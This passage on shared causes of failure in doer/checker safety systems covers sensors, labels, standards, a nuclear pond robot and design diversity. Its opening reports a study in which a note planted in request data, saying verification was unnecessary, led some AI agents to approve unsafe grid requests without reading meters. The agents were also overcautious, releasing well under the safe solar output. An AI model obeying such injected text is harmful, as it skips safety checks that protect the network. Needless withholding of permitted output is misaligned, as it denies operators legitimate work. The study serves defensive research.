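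Xia had expected the agents to trust the corrupted estimate, as a simple script did when it approved every unsafe request. Instead, the agents read the smart meters in 89–100% of episodes without a gate, and they caused no violations on 174 unsafe requests with corrupted telemetry. They were also cautious when nothing was wrong, releasing only 68–76% of the solar output they could safely have released. The simple script combined with the independent gate released 96%.

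The agents' checks were easy to weaken. When Xia added a note to the request data stating that verification was unnecessary, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, but none where the model predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. Wrong phase labels led to five more violations across the three agents. Applying the independent gate to the agents' decisions prevented seven of these eight violations and caused no new ones.

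In another experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. Its use was optional, but Haiku used it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Out of 164 unsafe requests, Haiku had 10 violations with the optional gate and 12 with the compulsory one, and Sonnet had 11 and 14. These differences could be due to chance. Nearly all the violations came from actions that the gate had approved, and most of these actions had wrong phase labels.

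A mandatory gate therefore protects against an agent that skips the check, but not against mistakes in the evidence the gate uses. The results come from one family of AI models on one simulated network, so they do not show how often other agents would check voluntarily.

### When the true answers come from the same sensor

Before deployment, developers measure a checker's coverage by comparing its decisions with labels that mark which actions were unsafe. People who make those labels from the checker's own sensor data will miss whatever the sensor missed.

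Suppose the delivery car's doer proposes 1,000 unsafe actions during testing, each towards an obstacle. The lidar records the obstacle in 900 cases, and dirt hides it in the other 100. The checker vetoes 891 of the 900 actions and none of the 100, so its true coverage is 89.1%.

| Source of the labels | Actions labelled unsafe | Of those, vetoed | Reported coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's lidar recordings | 900 | 891 | 99.0% |
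| Perfect knowledge | 1,000 | 891 | 89.1% |
| A roadside camera that misses 30% of obstacles at random | 700 | 624 | 89.1% |

With labels from the lidar, the developers count 9 checker misses instead of 109, because they score the 100 hidden obstacles as clear road and the checker appears to have been right to let the car continue. Independence matters more than completeness for this measurement. The roadside camera misses three times as many obstacles as the lidar but gives the correct coverage, because its misses are unrelated to the checker's.

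However, the camera must report few obstacles that aren't there. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* gives an example in which half of the cases that the reference marks as positive are negative, so a classifier that finds 80% of true cases appears to find only 50%. Such false positives make a safety case too pessimistic, while shared misses make it too optimistic. In a constructed example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a test that detects 80% of infections appears to detect 96% when its misses have a correlation of 0.4 with those of the reference test.

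*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the labels came from people reading the same images as the AI or had no identifiable source. One company's system found 92.3% of cases in a study where two people had labelled the same X-rays, but a version of it found 47.9% in a study where the labels came from separate three-dimensional scans. The two studies also differed in size and patients, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

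Alkhattab and Bokhary point out that hiding the AI's answers from the human readers does not solve the problem, because both will miss inflammation that the X-ray does not show. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several statistical corrections, and all performed poorly when errors in the test and the reference were linked.

Driving datasets have incomplete labels too. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) reports that relabelling the widely used KITTI dataset raised the number of marked objects from 39,597 to 63,348. One detector's accuracy score fell from 78.5 to 27.3 against the new labels. Much of the increase in marked objects came from small objects and from areas the original labellers had deliberately ignored. Clearly identifiable missing objects at least 40 pixels tall amounted to only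 2.4% of the original total. The new labels were made from the same images, so they cannot include anything the cameras failed to record.

Calibration and clock faults can also affect labels. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), which draws on practitioner interviews, reports that misaligned or unsynchronised sensors cause labels to drift from the objects they mark. If developers train the doer and score the checker with these labels, both may treat the shifted positions as correct.

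### Estimating reliability without true answers

Independent labels are expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate sensor reliability from the sensors' agreement alone. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that treats the presence of an object as an unknown. It uses which sensors detect an object in a given area at each moment, and finds the detection and false-alarm rates that best explain how often each combination of detections occurs.

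Three sensors that each report whether they detect an object can produce eight combinations of reports. The shares of the eight add up to 100%, so any seven of them determine the eighth. If the sensors' errors are independent, there are seven unknowns, which are how often an object is present and each sensor's detection and false-alarm rates. The software can usually solve for all seven, but it then has no data left to test whether the errors are independent.

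Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, showed with artificial data that the method gives correct reliabilities if its statistical model adequately describes the links between the sensors' errors. They consider checking that model without true answers the main difficulty. Adding sensors helps but doesn't settle whether the model is adequate. Four sensors provide 15 numbers for nine basic unknowns, which leaves six to describe any links. But there are 12 possible links between pairs of sensors, because each of the six pairs can have linked misses and linked false alarms.

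A fault that hides an object from every sensor is especially hard to detect. Suppose an obstacle is present at 1,000 of 10,000 moments. Slush hides it from all three sensors at 100 of those moments, and at the other 900 each sensor independently detects it 90% of the time. The data look exactly as if there had been only 900 obstacles and no slush. A method that assumes independence will estimate that each sensor detects 90% of obstacles and that one obstacle in 1,000 is missed by all three. The true figures are 81% and about one in 10.

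Results from real data are mixed. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) compared the method's estimates with labelled data and found them to be of the right order of magnitude but not exact. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used data from Waymo and produced estimates that were close but changed too much with the chosen settings to be robust.

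A large number of measurements can also give a false impression of precision. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) explain in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* that low sun or a gust of rain can cause errors in several successive measurements. A sensor that takes ten readings a second during five seconds of glare provides 50 readings but only one test of how it handles glare.

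Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, used a related method to assess a warning in 13 production car models. The cars' lane-keeping systems display whether they can detect the lane markings. The researchers compared this display with the confidence of a separate camera system and with the driver's steering over 37,353 seconds of driving. They estimated that the display showed a problem in only 47% of the seconds when the markings were hard to detect.

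This estimate also assumes that the three signals make independent errors. That is doubtful for two cameras looking through the same windscreen at the same road. If glare makes both cameras report markings that they cannot reliably see, the method may count those seconds as good conditions, and the true figure would be below 47%. But if the separate camera was sometimes unsure when the car's own camera could see well, the true figure could be higher. The driver's steering gives little evidence of which error occurred, because Yang and colleagues found that it mostly followed the shape of the road.

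These methods are useful for finding a sensor that performs much worse than the others. A developer who wants to use the results as evidence of independence still needs some labels from a source outside the group.

### A provenance test

Xia's gate depends on knowing where each piece of evidence comes from, which suggests a simple test for any comparison. The tester lists where each side gets its sensor data, calibration, clock, map, power and labels, then looks for sources that appear on both lists. Here is the test for the delivery car's distance to the pallet.

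| Source | Doer's lidar distance | Checker's radar distance | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Roof lidar | Bumper radar | None |
| Calibration | Factory target | Aligned to match the lidar | The lidar's alignment |
| Clock | Central clock | Central clock | The clock |
| Map | Lane map | None, uses the steering command | None |
| Power | Main branch | Backup branch | The switch between branches |
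| Labels used for scoring | Lidar recordings | Lidar recordings | The lidar |

The sensors are different, but the comparison still has four overlaps. Two, the calibration and the power, appear only when an entry is traced back another step. The radar has its own calibration file, but a technician created it by matching the radar to the lidar. If the lidar pointed two degrees to the left that day, the radar data will contain the same error.

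For each overlap, engineers should ask whether one fault there could make both sides wrong in a way that lets the unsafe action through. A wrong alignment could do this, so the technician should align the radar with a surveyed target instead. A clock fault could make both distances out of date, so the checker needs another way to tell how old its data are. A power fault that silences both sensors is less likely to let the unsafe action through, provided that the checker treats a missing reading as a reason to stop. The developers need scoring labels from a source other than the lidar, such as the roadside camera.

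The test must also cover the checker's prediction. If the checker subtracts a stopping distance from the radar distance, the table must also list the sources of that stopping distance. A checker with a perfect radar can still approve an unsafe action if it uses the doer's mistaken estimate of the road's grip.

Whether a sensor is independent depends on the fault. In Xia's study, the smart meters were independent of the corrupted telemetry but not of the phase records. When only the records were wrong, the solar telemetry was accurate and almost as useful as the meters. An engineer therefore has to assess a sensor's independence separately for each hazard.

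Engineers should repeat the test for every backup mode, because a sensor's output can keep the same name while its source changes, as the GPS position did on the Royal Majesty.

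## Finding shared causes and arguing that they are controlled

The provenance test covers one comparison at a time, but a vehicle contains many pairs of parts whose failures should be independent. Car and aircraft makers have standard procedures for searching an entire design for shared causes.

### Dependent-failure analysis in cars

Part 9 of ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, covers the analysis of dependent failures. These include common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which a fault in one part makes another part fail. For example, the delivery car's doer might crash and flood the data network with messages, so that the checker's veto arrives too late.

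Chonnad and colleagues distinguish two claims that suppliers can easily confuse. A checker has freedom from interference if no failure of the doer can make it fail. The doer and checker are independent only if, in addition, no shared root cause can make both fail. A checker with its own processor and protected memory may be free from interference but not independent, because it uses the doer's lidar.

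The analysis has five steps:

1. List the parts that need to be independent, such as the doer and the checker, or the main battery and the backup.
2. For each pair, look for initiators, the root causes that could make both fail.
3. Trace the coupling factors through which each initiator could reach both parts, such as a shared clock or input.
4. Choose a measure that removes the path or detects the failure in time.
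5. Test the measure, judge the remaining risk and repeat the work if the risk is too high.

Chonnad and colleagues recommend searching for shared causes both top-down and bottom-up. A top-down search starts from the harm, such as the car hitting the pallet, and works back to possible shared causes. It can begin while the architecture is still a sketch. A bottom-up search starts from a known initiator, such as a stopped clock, and follows its effects. It needs more design detail, but may reveal failures that the top-down search missed.

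The resulting report lists the initiators, the measures against them and the remaining risk. A chip supplier rarely knows what car its chip will go into, so its report also lists assumptions for the car maker to meet, for example that the car monitors the chip's supply voltage. If nobody at the car maker checks that assumption, the shared cause remains even though both companies have completed an analysis.

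A larger gap is that Part 9, as ISO states, does not address the nominal performance of electronic systems, so it does not cover a working lidar that cannot detect objects through spray. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that they are harder to control because engineers can often block shared hardware and software faults by technical means, but using different types of sensor only reduces the shared influences on performance.

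### Aviation's three searches

Aircraft designers divide the search for shared causes into three analyses. ARP 4761, the companion to the ARP 4754 development guidance, describes them. Its current edition, ARP 4761A, dates from December 2023.

| Analysis | What engineers start from | What they produce | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonal safety analysis | Drawings and inspections of each physical zone, with its equipment and installation rules | A list of places where one part could damage or disturb its neighbours | Links between distant parts, such as shared data |
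| Particular risks analysis | A list of hazards from outside the system, such as fire, lightning, hail, bird strikes and burst tyres | For each hazard, the parts it could disable together and the consequences | Hazards that are not on the list or are stronger than expected |
| Common mode analysis | The independence claims in the fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident | A justification for each claim, or a demand to change the design | Independence that the designers assumed without writing it down |

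On the delivery car, a zonal analysis should find the roof bracket that holds both the doer's camera and the checker's radar. A particular risks analysis that listed slush would cover its effects on the sensors, the brakes and the remote operator's view. A common mode analysis would examine the claim that the doer and the checker fail separately by looking for a shared map, calibration procedure or maintenance crew.

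Past accidents and incidents suggest how well these searches might work. Before flight 888T, workers rinsed the aircraft without protecting its angle-of-attack vanes. Engineers can find this shared cause in a common mode analysis if they check whether one maintenance mistake could affect all the vanes. At Forsmark, the safety analysis had not considered a voltage surge as large as the one that occurred, and a particular risks analysis with the same upper limit would have missed it too. The Royal Majesty is the hardest case because its GPS receiver and autopilot used different sources until the receiver switched to dead reckoning. Engineers would have had to repeat the common mode analysis for the receiver's backup mode.

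The three analyses give designers reasons to accept or reject a claim that two parts are independent, but they don't measure how independent the parts are. US aircraft designers need these reasons because the FAA otherwise treats the whole group of failures as a single failure.

### What the standards and driving rules require

The current edition of Part 9 is the second, from December 2018 (ISO, 2018). ISO has begun revising it, and comments on a working draft closed on 3 March 2026. A working draft is an early stage, so developers will probably use the 2018 text for some time.

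UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products (third edition, 2023), calls for a safety case and includes prompts to consider redundancy and common-cause failures, but it lets developers choose the architecture. It also requires an assessment by people independent of the developers. This assessment helps to expose weak arguments, but it doesn't remove the dependence between two components that share a lidar.

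UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, and the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. Both are in force in 2026. They require manufacturers to show an approval authority how the vehicle handles failures, and they list redundancy with a separate system as one option. Neither sets a maximum rate at which two channels may fail together. The EU regulation suggests an overall criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, and shared failures count towards that total, but the manufacturer still has to decide how much evidence of independence is enough.

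### What SafeDSE can check

SafeDSE, the design tool by Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, automates part of this work. For each function, it chooses a safety pattern, such as a doer/checker pair, and decides which processor core runs each component. It searches for the cheapest design that is fast enough and meets the separation rules.

Those rules depend on which faults the engineers want to guard against. In one example, the cheapest design used three cores to guard against random hardware faults. Guarding against design faults took only two, because a checker may share the doer's core in that case.

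A separate program then checks the design, and a generator turns the results into the safety argument. The generator produces an argument only if every lowest-level claim either cites a passed check or gives a reason for being open.

| Example | Lowest-level claims | Supported by a check |
|---|---|---|
| Random hardware faults | 31 | 16 (52%) |
| Hardware and design faults | 39 | 19 (49%) |
| Hardware and design faults, with three versions of some functions | 53 | 33 (62%) |

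The tool leaves five kinds of claim to engineers:

- **Method:** the checker's tests really catch the faults that matter.
- **Common cause:** the components do not fail together through anything they still share, such as an input or the link between them.
- **Fault reaction:** the system reaches a safe state in time after detecting a fault.
- **Process:** the developers followed the required development process.
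- **Partitioning:** where programs with different safety requirements share a core, a certified mechanism keeps them apart.

The percentages give every claim equal weight. In the delivery car, several supported claims might show that the doer and the checker run on different cards, while one open claim concerns the lidar they share. If that claim is false, the supported claims do little to protect anyone from the pallet.

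Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki also found a shared-input failure in their own tool. The checking program shared no code with the program that produced the designs, but its first version took execution times, costs and other values from the design it was checking. When the researchers corrupted copies of valid designs in 421 ways, this version rejected only 191. The generator wrote a safety argument for each of the other 230.

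They then made the checking program calculate these values from the original inputs, and it rejected all 421. The checking program still reads the same prepared input file as the design program, so a mistake in that file could cause errors in both. Every generated argument lists the file's correctness as an assumption.

### The safety case for a nuclear robot

*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) describes a safety case that Anderson published online for a hypothetical robot. The robot surveys a pond more than 10 metres deep that holds spent nuclear fuel. The main hazard is a collision with the pond or its contents. Anderson and Dennis put the dose to a nearby worker at less than 2 millisieverts, roughly what a person in Britain receives from natural sources in a year.

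The case consists of linked entries. Some are placeholders because there is no real robot to supply the evidence. The case gives two alternative ways to prevent a collision.

#### A guard with whiskers

The simpler method surrounds the robot with whiskers. When a whisker touches something, it operates a switch that cuts power to the propellers. In *Design and implementation of the Collision Avoidance guard is adequate*, Anderson describes this guard as independent of the control system "except for its power supply". If either the guard or the control system loses power, the propellers stop, so a complete power failure is safe. A surge may not be safe, because it might weld relay contacts shut.

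The guard also depends on the robot's speed because, as Anderson explains in *The guard is simple*, it cannot react in time if the propellers turn too fast. To limit the speed, a magnet on the propeller shaft produces a pulse on each turn, and a counter cuts the power if the pulses come too quickly. But if the magnet falls off, the pulses stop and a fast propeller looks stationary to the counter.

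*Collision Method 1* limits the control system to two demands on the guard a year. At that rate, the guard must fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. In *A combination of analyses has shown that the guard meets its reliability targets*, Anderson calls this target difficult to attain, even though the design has four redundant channels, any one of which can cut the power.

Shared causes could explain the difficulty. If each of the four channels failed once in 100 demands and their failures were independent, all four would fail together once in 100 million demands. But if just 1% of each channel's failures also disabled the other three, those shared failures alone would reach the allowed rate of one in 10,000. Anderson suggests adding a short-range analogue sonar that also cuts propeller power, which would help because it does not rely on touch.

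#### A verified program with monitors

The other method lets the robot steer away from an obstacle instead of just stopping. If either a learned image classifier or a separate collision sensor, such as sonar or lidar, detects an obstacle, a rule-based program selects how to avoid it. Anderson and Dennis judge that this method needs better verification tools before anyone can use it on a nuclear site.

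Several monitors watch the rule-based program. *Runtime Monitors and a WDT are implemented* places them on separate and diverse hardware, so a fault in the program's processor should not stop them. (WDT stands for watchdog timer.) The program and its monitors could still fail together because of the robot's sensors, power supply or environment.

**Sensors.** In the entry for the argument that the safety function is *adequately diverse, independent and segregated*, Anderson acknowledges that the monitors are "not diverse from the Sensors", because the monitors take their input from the sensors. One test in *Operational Monitor* checks whether the robot is moving too fast for its distance from an obstacle. If the collision sensor reports 3 metres when the true distance is 30 centimetres, the rule-based program may not turn the robot, and a monitor that uses the same reading will accept the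 speed.

The rule-based program and the collision sensor share a power source and the circuits that condition its output. Anderson uses this shared supply to argue that both are separate from the image classifier. It supports that claim, but it also means one supply fault can affect both the sensor and the program that needs its readings. The propellers use the same source but have their own conditioning circuits, which protect the electronics from disturbances caused by the motors.

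The *Environmental monitor* uses sensor data to decide whether conditions are suitable for the robot. Anderson notes that sonar distances can depend on the water's temperature and what is dissolved in it, both of which vary with depth. The temperature effect is fairly small. Sound travels about 2% faster in water at 20 °C than at 10 °C, which would change the measured distance to an obstacle 2 metres away by about 5 centimetres. An obstacle that absorbs sonar is more dangerous, because the sensor may not detect it at all.

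*Health Monitor* contains a better safeguard, a comparison with a separate temperature sensor. This brings in new data, although only about temperature.

In *A combination of analyses has shown that the SIF's SSC meets its reliability targets*, Anderson estimates that the safety function has a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴. With two collision demands a year, that gives 6 × 10⁻⁴ expected failures a year, or 1.2 × 10⁻³ when the entry includes a second hazard, splashing.

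This multiplication is valid only if the cause of a demand does not also make the safety function more likely to fail. Suppose one collision demand in 100 comes from cloudy, bubbly water that causes errors in the image classifier and also blinds the collision sensor. That adds 0.02 failures a year, more than 30 times the original figure for collisions.

In *All hazards are tolerable and ALARP holistically*, Anderson accepts that the rule-based program is a single point of failure and argues that the risk is still tolerable. (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable", the test in British safety law.) This position is reasonable for this robot because the dose is low. For a higher dose, Anderson suggests adding a timer that cuts the power if the program has not avoided the collision, or using the whisker guard as well.

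### A real robot with a shared lidar

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a comparable system on a four-wheeled inspection robot. Standard navigation software is the doer. The checker is a small program whose one rule is to stop the robot when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. In simulation and in the laboratory, it stopped the robot whenever it detected an obstacle that close.

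The checker and the doer use different programming languages, but they run on the same hardware and read the same lidar scan. Benjumea and colleagues call this a compromise for a proof of concept. They say a final version should keep the two systems independent, diverse and segregated, ideally with different computers and redundant sensors.

They proved that whenever the checker believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped. This proof does not cover the accuracy of the lidar or the time the robot takes to stop. They also proved that after a stop request, the software between the doer and the wheels replaces every movement command with a zero-speed command.

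That software passes on the doer's commands unless it receives a stop request. If the checker crashes before sending one, the software keeps passing on commands, just as it would if the path were clear. The whisker guard has a safer default, since the propellers stop when it loses power. The Safe-ROS checker could have a similar default if it regularly sent a "safe to move" message and the robot stopped when the messages ceased.

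| Feature | Whisker guard | Rule-based program with monitors | Safe-ROS prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle sensing | Its own touch switches | A separate collision sensor, but the monitors reuse the sensors' data | The doer's lidar scan |
| Computing | No software | Monitors on separate, diverse hardware | The doer's computer |
| Main remaining weakness | A surge or a failed speed limiter | A false distance that misleads the program and its monitors | A lidar fault, or a checker that falls silent |

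### The missing claims

Separate hardware supports only a claim about faults in that hardware. The nuclear robot's safety case needs further claims about shared causes, and each should come with a defeater, which is a stated reason the claim might be false or insufficiently supported. The table lists six of these claims with their defeaters.

| Missing claim | Evidence it needs | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
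| At least one monitor detects a false distance from the collision sensor | Tests that feed false distances to the running robot | Unless every monitor that uses distance gets it from that sensor |
| A supply fault that corrupts the rule-based program also stops the propellers | Tests with the voltage too low and too high while the propellers turn | Unless the motors keep running at a voltage that makes the computer miscalculate |
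| Water that confuses the image classifier leaves the collision sensor working | Simultaneous recordings from both sensors in clear, cloudy and bubbly water | Unless the propellers stir up silt and bubbles that block light and sound together |
| The robot detects when conditions become unsuitable | Comparison with instruments fixed in the pond | Unless the same conditions distort the environmental monitor's data |
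| The watchdog timer reacts when the program stops avoiding obstacles | Tests that freeze one task while the main loop keeps running | Unless the loop keeps resetting the timer after the sensor data have gone out of date |
| The speed limiter works whenever the whisker guard needs it | Tests with the magnet removed and the sensor cable cut | Unless missing pulses make a fast propeller look stationary |

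Some of these tests are quick, such as removing the magnet, which takes an engineer a few minutes. The water tests take much longer because the robot has to encounter enough bad conditions to show how often both sensors fail at once.

### Recording a shared input

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for the safety cases of autonomous systems, with funding from Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory. Each argument in the templates has claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them. The template for monitors uses three guards, one each for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. The nuclear robot's monitors are divided in much the same way.

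When an argument splits a claim into parts, the templates also call for a "side claim" that justifies the split. For the robot, the main claim might be that the monitors prevent a collision, and the parts would be that each of the three monitors works. The side claim would be that three working monitors are enough to prevent a collision. The argument should address a shared input in the side claim, because all three monitors can work as designed and still use the same false distance.

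Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false; for example, testers may have watched all three monitors accept a false distance. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim's support; for example, the tests may have given each monitor only correct data. Engineers can answer the undercutting defeater with better tests, but after a rebutting one they have to change the design or the claim.

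A sentence in a diagram leaves out much of what a later reader needs. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form that records what a defeater challenges, why it matters, who found it, when and where it applies, and how the team will respond. They based the form on a review of 46 papers. A card for the nuclear robot could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
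| Status | Open |
| What | Challenges the claim that the monitors catch wrong decisions about obstacles. A false distance from the collision sensor can mislead the program and the monitors together. |
| Why | Separate hardware protects the monitors from processor faults but not from false readings. The failure estimate treats these events as unrelated. |
| Who | A sonar engineer, and a reviewer who did not design the monitors |
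| When | Whenever the sensor freezes, drifts or misses an obstacle. Review after any change of sensor or software. |
| Where | Collision sensor, rule-based program and operational monitor, especially in cloudy or bubbly water |
| How | Add a short-range sonar that cuts propeller power directly. Test it with false readings from the main sensor. |
| Remaining risk | Bubbles may block both sonars. |

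The last row keeps the next designer from treating the added sonar as a complete solution. The review dates matter too, because a software update could switch a monitor to a different source without changing the architecture diagram.

Gohar and colleagues filled in one of the cards for a drone that combines radar, a camera and position broadcasts to avoid other aircraft. The drone's safety case included the assumption that combining the sensors made detection more reliable. According to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their shared errors. The problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions.

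The remedy proposed on that card is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This should reduce glare, but it would not correct a bad calibration, which is the cause given under "why". The form makes the mismatch easy to see, but somebody still has to read it critically. Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested the cards with users, and warn that a team could fill in cards for minor problems and leave out the serious ones.

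### How much diversity is worth

The usual remedy for a shared cause is diversity, which means building the components differently so that they are less likely to fail together. Engineers broadly agree that diversity can help, but they disagree about how much credit a safety case should give it.

The best-known evidence against assuming independence is an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986. Students at two US universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified missile-defence decision. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, far more than independent failures would produce.

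Supporters of diversity reply that imperfect diversity is still useful. In the earlier beta-factor example, where each component failed once in 1,000 demands, a β of 5% left the pair about 20 times less likely to fail than one component alone.

Both points can be true, and the disagreement matters most when someone has to put a number in a safety case. Suppose testers want to know whether β is 5% or 1%. In 100,000 demands on the same pair, they should expect about five joint failures at 5% and one at 1%, a difference barely large enough to tell the two values apart. If each component failed only once in 100,000 demands, they would need about 10 million demands to expect the same numbers of joint failures. They might also have to repeat the tests after retraining the doer, as the crash simulations by Terrosi and colleagues showed.

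Diversity also costs money that a developer could spend on making one component better. When Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki added the price of diverse development to their model, 9 of 54 optimal designs became 5% to 37% more expensive. Anderson's rule-based program is an example of the alternative. It makes decisions without a diverse partner and relies heavily on formal proof, which cannot correct a false distance.

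Knight and Leveson's programs all did the same job, so their result does not apply directly to a doer and a checker. But a doer and a checker can still share a wrong requirement, as the A340's fuel and warning computers did, or a bad input. For obstacle detection, adding a different type of sensor is therefore likely to help more than adding a second program that reads the same lidar.

Where nobody can measure the benefit of diversity, a safety case can limit how much benefit it claims. The British nuclear guidance recommends a floor of 10⁻⁵ on the probability of failure from common causes. If the delivery car's designers adopted that floor, they could claim some benefit from a radar-based checker. They could not claim a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ by adding a third and fourth channel, even if multiplying the channels' separate failure probabilities gave a far smaller number.
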